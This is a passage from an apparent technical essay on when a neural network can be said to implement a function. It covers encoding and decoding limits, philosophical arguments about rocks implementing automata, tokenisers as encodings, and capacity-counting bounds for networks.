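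The 2011 version of François Simon's *On The Capacity Of Noisy Computations* relaxes the rule about operands. The encoder may use all of them together, but both the encoder and the last step of the decoding must be injective. These conditions are again meant to stop the encoder and decoder from doing the computation themselves.

The argument uses entropy, which measures how much information a random quantity carries. A random three-bit string carries three bits of information and its parity carries one, so computing parity discards two bits. An injective map discards no information, so an injective encoder or decoder can't turn the string into its parity. Simon concludes that the encoder and decoder "cannot compute (at least totally)" a function that isn't injective.

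For a network without noise, an injective decoding D would have to assign exactly one output to each answer. This excludes M(a) = a as an implementation of parity, because the neuron gives each of the eight inputs a different output, and D would have to map those eight outputs to two answers.

Requiring E and D to be injective doesn't exclude the network that returns the first of two bits. E replaces (x₁, x₂) by (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂), the network drops the second bit, and D changes nothing. Both E and D are injective, and the network discards one bit of information, as XOR does, but E performs the only logical operation. The step neuron h(a) also still implements every function with two answers, because E can send inputs with one answer to positive numbers and inputs with the other to negative numbers. The entropy argument shows that the network must discard the information, but an injective encoder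 can arrange the inputs so that the network has nothing else to do. The qualification "at least totally" allows for this.

In Simon's model, the encoder has to do some of this arranging. It must send two inputs to codewords with the same device value exactly when the target function gives them the same answer. The proof compares the number of inputs that share an answer with the number of codewords that share a device value. This is the closest published result we know of to the counting condition above, though it concerns long random sequences and a noisy device.

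Simon also assumes that the encoder and decoder never make errors, and defends this partly by arguing that the device may be far more complex than either of them. In the case of the network that returns one bit, the encoder or decoder is instead far more complex than the network.

The older rule about separate operands does exclude the XOR encoding, because the encoding's first bit depends on both x₁ and x₂. When each input bit is encoded separately, no single step neuron can implement XOR. Each code can take only two values, so its contribution to the neuron's total is again a constant plus a multiple of the bit, and the argument about the four totals still applies.

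### Rocks and walls

Philosophers have a similar dispute about physical objects. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle claims that the wall behind him is running Wordstar, an old word-processing program, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. He also claims that a big enough wall would run any program. Shagrir (2022) points out in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that Searle offers no proof, but Jack Copeland later proved a version of the claim. Given any description of a machine and an algorithm, we can label the parts of an object so that it fits the description, as long as the object has enough distinguishable parts.

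Searle grants that a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result. His deeper objection is that computational states "are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics," so physical states count as computational only relative to an observer who gives them that role.

In 1988, Hilary Putnam gave a detailed proof of a similar claim about finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a finite number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the proof. We can map an automaton that alternates between states A and B onto a rock observed for seven minutes. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because changing outside influences such as gravity and radiation affect it. If s₁ to s₇ are its conditions in the seven successive minutes,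 we can define state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, so under this mapping it has followed the automaton's rule. The same method works for any automaton without inputs.

Putnam's proof and the one for networks both work by finding enough distinct states or outputs and grouping them to fit the target. Putnam gets distinct states by assuming that the rock never repeats one, and the network proof gets distinct outputs from the continuity of M. However, Putnam groups internal states and accepts that inputs and outputs can't be mapped arbitrarily, whereas the network proof allows any mapping of inputs and outputs and ignores everything inside the network.

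Putnam and Searle both rely on the simple mapping account, on which a system implements a computation if some mapping makes the system's changes of state mirror the computation's. *Computation in Context* (2024) notes that the account is appealing because it needs only the familiar idea of a structure-preserving map. Shagrir explains that if every object therefore implemented every algorithm, the search for faster algorithms would be pointless, because a rock would already be running all of them.

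### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do, so at best the rock reproduces one run of the automaton. An implementation must also behave correctly in situations that never arise. If the rock had been in state a under slightly different conditions, it might not have gone on to state b. The automaton may also have states C and D that never come up in those seven minutes, and nothing in the rock corresponds to the rule that D follows C.

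But Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he finds a way around it. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably passes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. Each dial setting gives a different sequence of clock states, so we can match a separate sequence to the run that starts from each of the automaton's states. This mapping meets all the "what if" requirements, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. In his view, this shows only that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

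Adding inputs makes the trick harder but doesn't prevent it. Suppose one machine always outputs 0, and a second machine tests whether its input is prime, then outputs 0 regardless of the result. If we give the first machine a dial and a memory that records every input, we can map each possible record to the state the second machine would be in after those inputs. The first machine then implements the second, even though it never tests whether its input is prime. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but accepts it for automata whose states have no parts.

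He therefore turns to combinatorial-state automata, in which each state is a list of components and a rule specifies how each component's next value depends on the others. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the rule must hold for every combination of values. Suppose there are three components and each region records only its own history and the inputs. The recording trick fails, because the rule requires each region's next state to depend on the other two regions, and here it doesn't.

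The trick works again only if every region records the complete previous state of all three, but then the system triples in size at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. An automaton complex enough to describe a brain would have far more than three components, so a fake implementation of it would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity. Chalmers therefore argues that no realistic system could be a fake, although the definition still admits fakes in principle.

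This argument depends on the requirement of separate regions. Chalmers shows that if the value of each component can depend in any way on the state of the whole system, the extra structure disappears and the earlier tricks work again. He also admits that the requirement may be too strict, since computers with virtual memory move a value from place to place.

Shagrir thinks Chalmers has gone a long way towards blocking the claim that everything implements everything. This leaves the harmless claim that everything implements something, which for a rock is perhaps an automaton with a single state. Other critics want further limits on which physical states we may group together, such as a requirement that they be physically similar. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton's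 run over a finite period. Chalmers doesn't dispute that Putnam's rock reproduces such a trace.

The objection about unrealised situations does not work against free encodings of a network's inputs, because the defining equation covers every x in X, including inputs that nobody tries. If we had given the neuron M(a) = a the string 011 instead of 010, it would have received 3 and returned 3, and D₁ would have correctly decoded that output as 0.

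Chalmers's requirement of separate parts is more useful here. Applied to a network's inputs, it would require each bit to have its own coordinate, much as Elias gave each operand its own code. M(a) = a would fail this requirement because it has only one coordinate for three bits. Restricting E and D in this way is one way to make claims about networks informative. Claims about a network's internal steps also need limits. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report a theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* showing that Putnam's and Searle's problem returns for those steps when the mappings are unrestricted.

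## Which limits on encoding and decoding make the claim informative?

An identity network returns its input unchanged, so D(M(E(x))) equals D(E(x)), and the encoding E and decoding D compute any function the network implements. This makes the identity network a good test for any proposed limit on E and D. If some permitted pair lets it implement parity, the limit still allows E and D to do all the computation.

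### Fixing the maps in advance

The simplest limit is to fix E and D before choosing f. A network M then implements exactly one function, D∘M∘E. For example, let E₁ again send each three-bit string to the number it represents in binary, and let D send outputs above 1/2 to 1 and all others to 0. The neuron M(a) = a outputs 0 on 000 and at least 1 on every other string, so with E₁ and D it implements OR.

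To implement parity through the same pair, a network has to output more than 1/2 at the inputs 1, 2, 4 and 7, but not at 0, 3, 5 and 6. Seven ReLU neurons can do this:

M(a) = ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(a − 2) + 2 ReLU(a − 3) − 2 ReLU(a − 4) + ReLU(a − 5) + ReLU(a − 6).

This network outputs exactly 1 on the first four inputs and exactly 0 on the others. The parity table is now in the network's coefficients rather than in the decoding.

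Fixing the encoding and decoding stops the identity neuron from counting as an implementation of parity only if the fixed pair is a sensible one. If someone fixed D₁, the decoding that contains the parity table, the identity neuron would still implement parity. A fixed pair can also do general-purpose computation that isn't tailored to any particular function, like the encoding that supplies all the products of the input bits. People usually avoid both problems by choosing a convention that existed before the claim, such as decimal digits. However, this excludes networks that use another convention. For example, a network that adds perfectly but writes the units digit first doesn't implement addition under the usual decoding, although reversing the digits would be trivial.

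### One pair for many functions and every length

We can also require one encoding and decoding pair to serve a whole family of functions, with a separate network for each. E₁ and D₁ meet this requirement for all 256 functions from three bits to one. D₁ maps the outputs 0 and 1 to themselves, so a network that outputs 1 on 111 and 0 on the other strings implements AND through this pair, and similar networks implement the other functions. The requirement therefore doesn't rule out the claim that the identity neuron implements parity, but parity is the only one of these functions that the neuron implements through this pair.

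Another requirement is that a single program define E and D for inputs of every length. This rules out lookup tables for functions without a pattern, because a finite program can't list infinitely many unrelated answers. But parity has a pattern, so D₁ extends to every length as "write the number in binary and test whether the count of ones is odd". The identity neuron therefore implements parity on strings of any length, provided it can handle whole numbers of any size. The drawback of this requirement is that a claim must be about a family of networks, with one for each length, rather than a single network with a fixed number of inputs.

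### Limiting what the maps may compute

Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the encoding and decoding maps must be too weak to solve the problem themselves. His main example is a waterfall, which computes chess moves under a suitable labelling of its states, much as Putnam's rock follows an automaton's rule. But to get a move out of it, we would need a program that turns a chess position into an initial state and reads a move off the final state. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and uses similar amounts of time and memory.

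He adds that every computational problem already comes with assumptions about encoding. For example, if we write whole numbers as lists of their prime factors, the identity function solves the factoring problem.

Complexity theorists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. If a problem counted as hardest whenever a polynomial-time program could solve every other problem in P with its help, then every problem in P would count, because the program could ignore the help and solve the other problem directly. A common remedy is to allow the program only a logarithmic amount of working memory, which for an input of a million bits is a small multiple of twenty bits.

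The same remedy works for identity networks. If E and D each run in logarithmic memory, so does their composite D∘E. An identity network therefore can't implement any function that needs more than logarithmic memory.

Parity needs only one bit of memory, so keeping the encoder and decoder from computing it requires a stricter limit. One option is to require both to be circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with constant depth and size polynomial in the input length. A theorem from the 1980s shows that such circuits can't compute parity. An encoder followed by a decoder is still a circuit of this kind, so no permitted pair lets an identity network implement parity on strings of every length.

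This limit is the most direct answer to the problem, but it has three drawbacks. First, researchers can often only conjecture how much computation a function needs. Second, if f is very easy, such as returning the first bit, hardly any useful map takes less computation than f. Third, limits on how computation grows with input size don't apply to a single finite function, so we would have to count gates or measure the length of the program that defines the maps. These measures can still be informative. For example, a decoding that lists all 10²⁰ sums of two ten-digit numbers is far longer than one that reads digits.

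### Encoding symbol by symbol

We can extend Elias's rule from operands to single symbols by giving every bit its own coordinate. This rules out the neuron M(a) = a but still allows an identity network with three coordinates, which implements parity if the decoder D tests whether the number of ones is odd.

The decoding therefore needs the same limit. Suppose D must read each symbol of the answer from a single output coordinate. Then no permitted decoding can recover the parity from the identity network, because each of the network's outputs depends on only one input bit and changing any of the three bits changes the parity.

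The limit depends on what counts as a symbol. If the whole three-bit string is one symbol, E₁ is permitted again. The slide rule's encoding is permitted if each number is one symbol, because it takes the logarithm of each factor separately, but not if each digit is one symbol. With a small, fixed alphabet, the code for each symbol is an entry in a short table and can't contain information about the rest of the string. However, the limit also excludes useful codes that combine symbols, such as error-correcting codes and tokens that stand for several digits.

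### One code for inputs and answers

Suppose the inputs and answers belong to the same set, and D has to reverse E. Then M implements f when M(E(x)) = E(f(x)) for every x. If M is an identity network, this becomes E(x) = E(f(x)), and because E is injective, f(x) = x. An identity network can therefore implement only the identity function.

This blocks parity by the identity network, but not by one that does almost as little. Let us write the answers to three-bit parity as 000 and 001, so that they are three-bit strings too. Now consider the network that keeps the last bit and sets the first two to 0, and the encoding

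E(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁, x₂, x₁ XOR x₂ XOR x₃).

The encoding E again computes the answer itself, because the last encoded bit is the parity of the input. On 110, for example, E gives 110 and the network returns 000. E leaves 000 and 001 unchanged, so the network's output is the correct answer encoded with E.

If the same code E is used for inputs and outputs, it only relabels the elements of the set, so it preserves what happens when we apply f repeatedly. If f returns x to itself after exactly three steps, M does the same to E(x). A network that only swaps pairs of inputs therefore can't implement such a function. A single code doesn't suit many networks, though, because their inputs and answers don't naturally belong to the same set. For example, an image classifier takes a picture and returns a label.

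### Leaving a margin for noise

We can also require the answer to stay correct when noise slightly changes the numbers. This requirement alone doesn't rule out the claim that the neuron M(a) = a computes parity. E₁ uses whole numbers, so a decoding that rounds the output before looking up the parity will tolerate any error below 1/2.

The requirement is more restrictive if the network's inputs must also stay within a fixed range. Suppose the network takes a single number between 0 and 1, and noise of up to 0.05 must never make two encoded inputs indistinguishable. Encoded inputs must then be more than 0.1 apart, so at most ten fit. That is enough for the eight three-bit strings but not for the sixteen four-bit strings. However, an identity network with one coordinate per bit has room for strings of any length, and D can still compute their parity. The margin doesn't restrict what D computes,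 but it limits how much information each number can carry, which excludes constructions that store an arbitrarily long string in the digits of a single number.

These limits are most useful together. The claim that the earlier network M implements XOR meets all of them, at least for two-bit strings. The encoding gives each bit its own coordinate, the decoding compares one number with 1/2, and both use 0 and 1 for bits. Neither map depends on XOR or comes close to computing it.

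### Comparing whole models of computation

Theorists face the same problem when they compare entire models of computation, such as programming languages or types of abstract machine. One model may work on strings and another on numbers, so comparing them requires an encoding.

Boker and Dershowitz (2005), in *Comparing Computational Power*, treat a model of computation as the set of functions it computes on some domain. Some of these functions may be undefined for some inputs, as when a program never halts. Model A simulates model B through an injective encoding ρ if, for every function g in B, there is a function f in A such that

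f(ρ(x)) = ρ(g(x)) for every x in the domain of B.

The same ρ has to work for all the functions in B, and for both their inputs and their outputs. A is at least as powerful as B if it simulates B through some ρ.

Textbooks also compare models by containment. A model is considered strictly stronger than another on the same domain if it computes all the other's functions and more. Boker and Dershowitz show that these two ways of comparing models conflict. Their example uses the recursive functions, the functions on the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … that a program can compute given unlimited time and memory.

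Each recursive function f has an "even" version that sends an even number n to 2f(n/2) and leaves every odd number unchanged. For instance, the even version of "add 1" sends 0 to 2, 2 to 4 and 1 to 1. The even versions are only some of the recursive functions, because none of them changes an odd number. But through the encoding ρ(n) = 2n, they simulate all the recursive functions. If we also treat a class as strictly stronger than any class it strictly contains, the even functions are strictly stronger than themselves, because they are as powerful as the recursive functions, which strictly contain them.

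The problem also affects a standard abstract machine. A two-counter machine stores two natural numbers and can only add 1 to them, subtract 1 from them and test whether they are 0. It can't compute 2ˣ from x. But as Boker and Dershowitz point out in *The Church-Turing Thesis over Arbitrary Domains* (2008), it can simulate every recursive function if n is encoded as 2ⁿ.

Requiring ρ to be a bijection doesn't solve this. *The Influence of Domain Interpretations on Computational Models* shows that an encoding of a domain into itself is harmless for every model only if it is a "narrow permutation", a rearrangement of the domain that, when applied repeatedly, returns every element to its starting point within some fixed number of steps. Two harmless encodings can combine into a harmful one. For example, one narrow permutation swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on, and another leaves 0 alone and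 swaps 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. Applying the first and then the second sends 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6, and so on, so 0 never returns to its starting point.

Boker and Dershowitz instead change the definition of "stronger". Model A is strictly stronger than model B if A can simulate B through some injective encoding and B can't simulate A through any. The even functions and the recursive functions can simulate each other, so they are equally powerful under this definition. The recursive functions remain strictly stronger than the primitive recursive functions, which are the functions a program can compute if the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts.

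### Why no encoding can go beyond the recursive functions

Boker and Dershowitz call a model hypercomputational if it computes all the recursive functions and at least one uncomputable function. They prove that no injective encoding, even an uncomputable one, makes the recursive functions equivalent to such a model.

The proof uses the successor function, which adds 1. Suppose the recursive functions simulate a larger set through ρ. The larger set contains the successor function, so there is a recursive function s with s(ρ(n)) = ρ(n + 1). A program can therefore compute ρ(n) by starting with the constant ρ(0) and applying s to it n times. It can also reverse ρ on any encoded number by computing ρ(0), ρ(1), ρ(2) and so on until it finds a match.

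For any function g in the larger set, some recursive function f simulates g, so g(n) = ρ⁻¹(f(ρ(n))). A program can carry out all three steps, so g is recursive and the larger set contains no new functions.

The theorem applies to whole models and gives no such guarantee for a single function. The course notes *Nowhere to Hide* give an example based on the halting problem, which asks whether a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, ever halts when started on an empty tape. No program can answer this for every machine. But if we assign the numbers 1, 3, 5, … to the machines that halt and 0, 2, 4, … to those that don't, we can answer the question by checking whether a machine's number is odd. The lowest number of each kind, 1 or 0, can represent the answer, so inputs and answers share one code.

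The trick makes other functions uncomputable, including the successor function. If a program could compute successor in the new code, we could use it to compute the code itself and then solve the halting problem. Boker and Dershowitz therefore call a representation of the natural numbers effective if a Turing machine can compute the successor function in it. They prove that in every effective representation, Turing machines compute exactly the recursive functions.

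Some functions are uncomputable in every code. One example is a permutation whose cycle lengths are exactly the standard code numbers of the Turing machines that don't halt. Relabelling the elements doesn't change its cycle lengths.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out trivial implementations of finite functions, because all finite functions are computable. For example, the identity neuron implements parity with a decoding that has only eight entries and is therefore computable. The proof doesn't help either, because it shows that a program can compute ρ, which a program can always do on a finite domain with a lookup table.

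Even a code with an easy successor function can contain the result of a long computation. For example, we could encode n as the pair (n, b), where b is 1 if the number of primes up to n is odd and 0 otherwise. To get from the code for n to the code for n + 1, we only have to test whether n + 1 is prime and flip b if it is. But anyone given the pair for a ten-digit number can read off b without counting hundreds of millions of primes.

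The proof also requires inputs and outputs to use the same code. In a counterexample from Boker and Dershowitz, each n is encoded as 2n if program n halts on every input, and as 2n + 1 if it doesn't. Ordinary functions remain computable, because a program can recover n by halving the number and rounding down. But the number's parity also shows whether program n halts on every input, which no program could compute from n alone. A program that adds 1 would have to compute the extra bit for n + 1 if outputs used the same code, but not if outputs are ordinary numbers. The working definition has separate maps E and D, so it allows the same trick on infinite domains.

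Weak limits on encodings are especially a problem for yes-or-no questions, because the answer doesn't have to be encoded again. A finite automaton reads a string once from left to right and has a fixed amount of memory. Endrullis, Grabmayer and Hendriks (2015), in *Regularity Preserving but not Reflecting Encodings*, prove that for any countable collection of yes-or-no questions about strings, there is one bijective encoding that lets finite automata answer them all. If encodings only had to be bijective, finite automata would be as powerful as Turing machines at deciding such questions.

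### The tokeniser as an encoding

A language model's tokeniser encodes text as tokens and decodes tokens back into text, and nobody designed it for one particular problem. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging symbols that often occur next to each other.

*The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) calls a tokeniser exact if encoding any text and then decoding it returns the same text. It shows that an exact tokeniser has an injective encoder and a surjective decoder. The working definition has the same two conditions, but Gastaldi and colleagues have a different purpose. They want a model's estimates of text probabilities to approach the true ones if its estimates of token probabilities do.

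Real tokenisers don't always meet these conditions. Some convert capitals to lower case, remove accents or standardise spaces first, and some use one "unknown" token for all unfamiliar characters, so different texts can produce the same tokens. Decoding is usually many-to-one as well. If the vocabulary contains "t", "h", "e", "th" and "he", three different token strings decode to "the". Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues count 78 token strings for "Hello, world" in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024).

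An exact tokeniser can add information to the text it encodes. Gastaldi and colleagues describe one whose encoder appends a bit recording whether the text describes a Turing machine and an input on which it halts. The decoder deletes the bit and recovers the text, so the tokeniser is exact, but no program can compute the encoder's output for every text.

Ordinary tokenisers are much simpler and meet most of the limits above. Developers fix them before anyone poses a particular problem, and they use the same vocabulary for prompts and replies. The decoder joins the pieces of text that the tokens stand for. But the encoder doesn't work symbol by symbol, because a character's token can depend on its neighbours. Models also split numbers differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models give every digit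 its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

The person who writes the prompt also controls part of the encoding. In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to count letters in random strings. They wrote the strings in four formats, which the tokeniser splits differently, and used 1,000 strings for each setting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model counted the letter a in strings of a's and b's, writing out its reasoning before answering.

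| Format | 10–20 letters | 20–30 letters | 30–40 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 45.7 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Spaces between letters | 58.4 | 24.9 | 10.9 |
| Commas and spaces between letters | 55.4 | 38.6 | 28.1 |
| Each letter exactly one token | 96.8 | 81.6 | 56.1 |

The network's parameters and the counting problem were the same in all four formats. A program can insert the separators without counting anything, so the encoding doesn't supply the answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to tokens that merge several letters, which hides the individual letters from the model. When the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, the format made much less difference, and accuracy on strings of 30 to 40 letters was between 6.4% and 10.2% with all four.

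A claim that a model can count letters therefore has to specify the format and whether M includes the loop that lets the model write out its reasoning. Even in the best format, the model was wrong on many long strings.

Changing a prompt's format changes only the input. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, varied inputs and outputs separately. They trained small four-layer transformers from scratch to add three-digit numbers, writing the units digit first. They used either one token per number or one token per digit for the problem, and made the same choice separately for the answer, giving four combinations. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on 500 test problems, averaged over the five most accurate saved versions for each combination.

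| | Answer split into digits | Answer as one token |
|---|---|---|
| Problem split into digits | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| One token per number in the problem | 98.6 | 85.3 |

If M outputs the answer one digit at a time, each forward pass chooses among ten tokens, but if it outputs the whole number as one token, a single pass has to choose among a thousand. The abstract function f is addition in both cases, but the two decodings require M to compute different functions.

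Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output format causes most of the difference in performance. The accuracies in the table don't show this on their own. On average, switching the answer from digits to one token lowers accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, while making the same switch in the problem lowers it by 7.5. The table also covers only the best saved versions, so it leaves out less successful training runs. The training curves are better evidence, because models with the same output format learned in similar ways, whatever the input format.

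Representing a number as a single token can work better than splitting it into digits if the token's vector makes the number's structure accessible. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares digit tokens with BitTokens, which encode each number's binary form in a single token. In one training mix, both scored 0.965 out of 1 on addition, but BitTokens scored higher on multiplication (0.985 against 0.797) and division (0.983 against 0.550).

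The effect of formatting also varies between models. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that most models handled arithmetic with formatted numbers about as well as with plain ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse with formatted numbers.

Papers rarely report these differences. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the tested models split numbers into tokens, and 83 compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning the difference.

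## How does one network implementing a function differ from a class having the capacity to?

Even with the encoding E and decoding D fixed, a claim may not specify the network's parameters. Let M_θ be the map that an architecture computes with parameters θ. The architecture has the capacity to implement f if M_θ implements f for at least one θ.

The symbols ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is") help distinguish the claims. The object that ∃ introduces may depend on variables introduced to its left, but not on those introduced to its right. In the table, "correct" means D(M_θ(E(x))) = f(x).

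| Claim | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| ∀x: correct | This network, with these parameters θ, implements f. |
| ∃θ ∀x: correct | Some setting of the parameters implements f. |
| ∃E, D ∀f ∃θ ∀x: correct | One encoding and decoding serve every f in a family, and each f has its own parameters. |
| ∃θ ∀f ∃π ∀x: correct | One network serves every f, and a prompt π selects f. |
| ∃θ ∀n ∀x of length n: correct | One network handles inputs of every length. |
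| ∀n ∃θ ∀x of length n: correct | Every length has a suitable network, possibly a different one each time. |

All rows except the third take E and D as given. In the row with the prompt, the network receives π followed by E(x).

### Swapping the order

No setting θ of the weights and bias makes a step neuron h(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) compute XOR, but for every input x, some setting gives the right answer. With both weights at 0, a bias of 0 makes the neuron output 1, which is correct for 01 and 10, and a bias of −1 makes it output 0, which is correct for 00 and 11. So "∀x ∃θ" is true here, but "∃θ ∀x" is false. Similarly, trying many prompts on each test question and counting it as solved if any of them works shows only that each solved question has a prompt that works, not that one prompt works for all of them.

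Swapping the quantifiers on f and θ matters just as much. The neuron h(wx + b) can implement all four functions from one bit to one bit. The settings (w, b) = (0, −1) and (0, 0) give the constants 0 and 1, (1, −1) copies the bit and (−1, 0) flips it. Each function f therefore has a setting θ that implements it, but no single θ implements all four, because each setting gives only one function.

The same goes for f and the pair E, D. As we saw with the neuron M(a) = a, every function from three bits to one has a pair with which the neuron implements it, but no pair works for more than one function.

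A prompt lets one network compute many functions because it is an extra input. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, contrast two theorems. The older one states that for every computable function, there is a transformer that computes it. Theirs states that there is a single transformer such that every computable function f has a prompt π_f with which that transformer computes f(x) for every x. Here M includes the loop that generates text.

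The theorem isn't trivial, because the maps that encode x and read off the answer don't depend on f, and the prompt doesn't depend on x. The primality test built from simple sums didn't meet the second condition, because we wrote a new prompt for every number. Qiu and colleagues rule out three trivial explanations. The transformer can't have memorised all computable functions, since there are infinitely many and it has finitely many parameters of finite size. The prompt can't list the answers when there are infinitely many inputs. The encoding and decoding can't compute many of the functions, because they run in time proportional to the lengths of the input and the answer.

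The second argument doesn't apply to finite functions, because a finite prompt can contain the whole table of such a function, and the network then only has to look up a row.

### How many functions fit into a class?

Suppose E and D are fixed and a network's parameters take up P bits in total. There are 2^P possible settings, and each gives one function from X to Y, so the class contains at most 2^P functions. There are |Y|^|X| functions from X to Y, where |X| and |Y| are the sizes of the two sets. A class that can implement all of them therefore needs

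P ≥ |X| log₂ |Y|.

A function from ten bits to one has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs and two possible outputs for each, so a class that covers every such function needs at least 1,024 parameter bits. Thirty-two 32-bit parameters would be enough only if no two settings gave the same function. For all functions from pairs of three-digit numbers to the 1,999 possible sums, the minimum is about 11 million bits.

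This limit applies to the family as a whole. Addition is one of the functions in the second example, and we have seen that a circuit of ninety gates computes it. A class whose only member is an adder needs no parameter bits.

The same limit applies to prompts, because a fixed network computes at most one function for each prompt. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token carries 17 bits. For one network to compute every Boolean function of ten bits, each in response to its own prompt, some prompts must be at least 61 tokens long.

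The count fails if E or D may change with f. If D is chosen from a list of 2^Q decodings, there are 2^(P+Q) combinations of parameters and decoding, so the limit applies only to the sum P + Q. The neuron M(a) = a has P = 0, and its decoding for parity is a list of eight one-bit answers. Eight bits are exactly enough to specify any one of the 256 functions from three bits to one. If D may be anything, the count places no limit on the network.

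The limit still applies if the encoding is the same for every f, however much the encoding computes. For example, with the encoding that supplied all the products of the input bits, the neuron still has 1,023 weights and a bias to set for ten bits, and only these can depend on which function we want.

Theorems often allow parameters to be real numbers, which gives an architecture infinitely many possible settings. The number of functions it can compute is still finite if the inputs and outputs come from finite sets. Baldi and Vershynin (2019) therefore count functions instead of settings in *The capacity of feedforward neural networks*. They define an architecture's capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions it can compute as its weights vary. This capacity is a number, whereas "the capacity to implement f" is a property that an architecture has or lacks.

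A step neuron with n binary inputs has a capacity between n(n − 1)/2 and n² bits. With two inputs, it can compute 14 of the 16 Boolean functions, all except XOR and its negation, so its capacity is log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits. With ten inputs, its capacity is at most 100 bits, so it can compute at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ Boolean functions, even with infinitely precise weights.

Baldi and Vershynin also bound the capacity of layered networks of step neurons. If the layers have n₁, n₂, …, n_L neurons, counting the inputs as the first layer, the capacity is at most the sum of n_k · n_{k+1} · min(n₁, …, n_k) over k from 1 to L − 1. Under mild conditions on the layer sizes, it is also at least a fixed fraction of this sum. For ten inputs, nine hidden neurons and one output, the sum is 900 + 81 = 981 bits. Covering all Boolean functions of ten bits takes 1,024 bits, so nine hidden neurons are too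 few.

### Networks that compute many features at once

Micah Adler and Nir Shavit use a similar count in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* to limit how many features a network can compute with few neurons. They define a parameter-driven algorithm for a family 𝓕 of functions as a fixed procedure T that satisfies

T(P(F), u) = F(u) for every F in 𝓕 and every input u,

where P(F) is the string of parameters for F. This is the third row of the table, with the encoding and decoding inside T. There are no restrictions on T, which doesn't even have to be computable, so the result holds for any activation function and any arrangement of neurons.

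The theorem is that for almost all F in 𝓕, the string P(F) has at least log₂ |𝓕| bits. In the proof, a sender identifies one function F in 𝓕 by transmitting P(F), and the receiver runs T on every input to find out which function it is. If most of the strings were shorter than log₂ |𝓕| bits, this would compress messages more than is possible. The bound holds exactly if all strings have the same length. If lengths vary, some strings can be shorter, but fewer than one function in a thousand can have a string more than ten bits below the bound.

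Adler and Shavit apply this to networks that compute m′ features, each the AND of two input bits. Once we fix the m′ pairs of bits, every order of the outputs is a different function, so the family has at least m′! members. Its parameters need at least log₂(m′!) bits, which grows in proportion to m′ log m′. For a million features, this is about 18.5 million bits. If all the parameters are 16-bit numbers in one square matrix, the layer needs at least 1,075 neurons.

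In general, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n such features, if each parameter has a constant number of bits and the layers are square matrices. This is more than n, so superposition helps. But computing m′ features takes at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons, whereas representing them takes only about log m′ when few are active at once. A construction in the same paper comes close to the lower bound for computing, with about √m′ × log m′ neurons for inputs with few active bits.

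Much of the bound comes from the order of the outputs. If the correct outputs may appear in any order, the factor m′! disappears and the family contains only the possible sets of pairs. With 2,000 input bits and a million features, the number of bits required falls from more than 18 million to about 2 million. A decoding that could reorder the outputs differently for each function would have the same effect.

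The bound still holds when some errors are allowed, provided that the functions in the family differ enough. If they all agreed except on one input, an algorithm that was allowed to get that input wrong would need no parameters. Adler and Shavit therefore count only functions that differ from one another on a share of inputs more than twice the permitted error rate, so that a receiver can still tell which one the sender meant. With 1% errors on suitable test inputs, the requirement for a million features falls only from about 18.5 to 18.1 million bits.

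Adler and Shavit's theorem applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every function in a family, although the abstract presents it as a limit on what "a network with n neurons" can compute. They point out that the theorem gives no bound for any particular function. For example, a million ANDs that follow a regular pattern, such as the AND of each bit with its neighbour, may have a very short description. They also accept that a trained language model represents only one function, and apply their bound to what its architecture could express before training.

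### Why lookup tables make capacity cheap

Every finite function has a network that stores its table. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, give a construction with one hidden ReLU neuron for each possible input. On two bits, the four neurons are

ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

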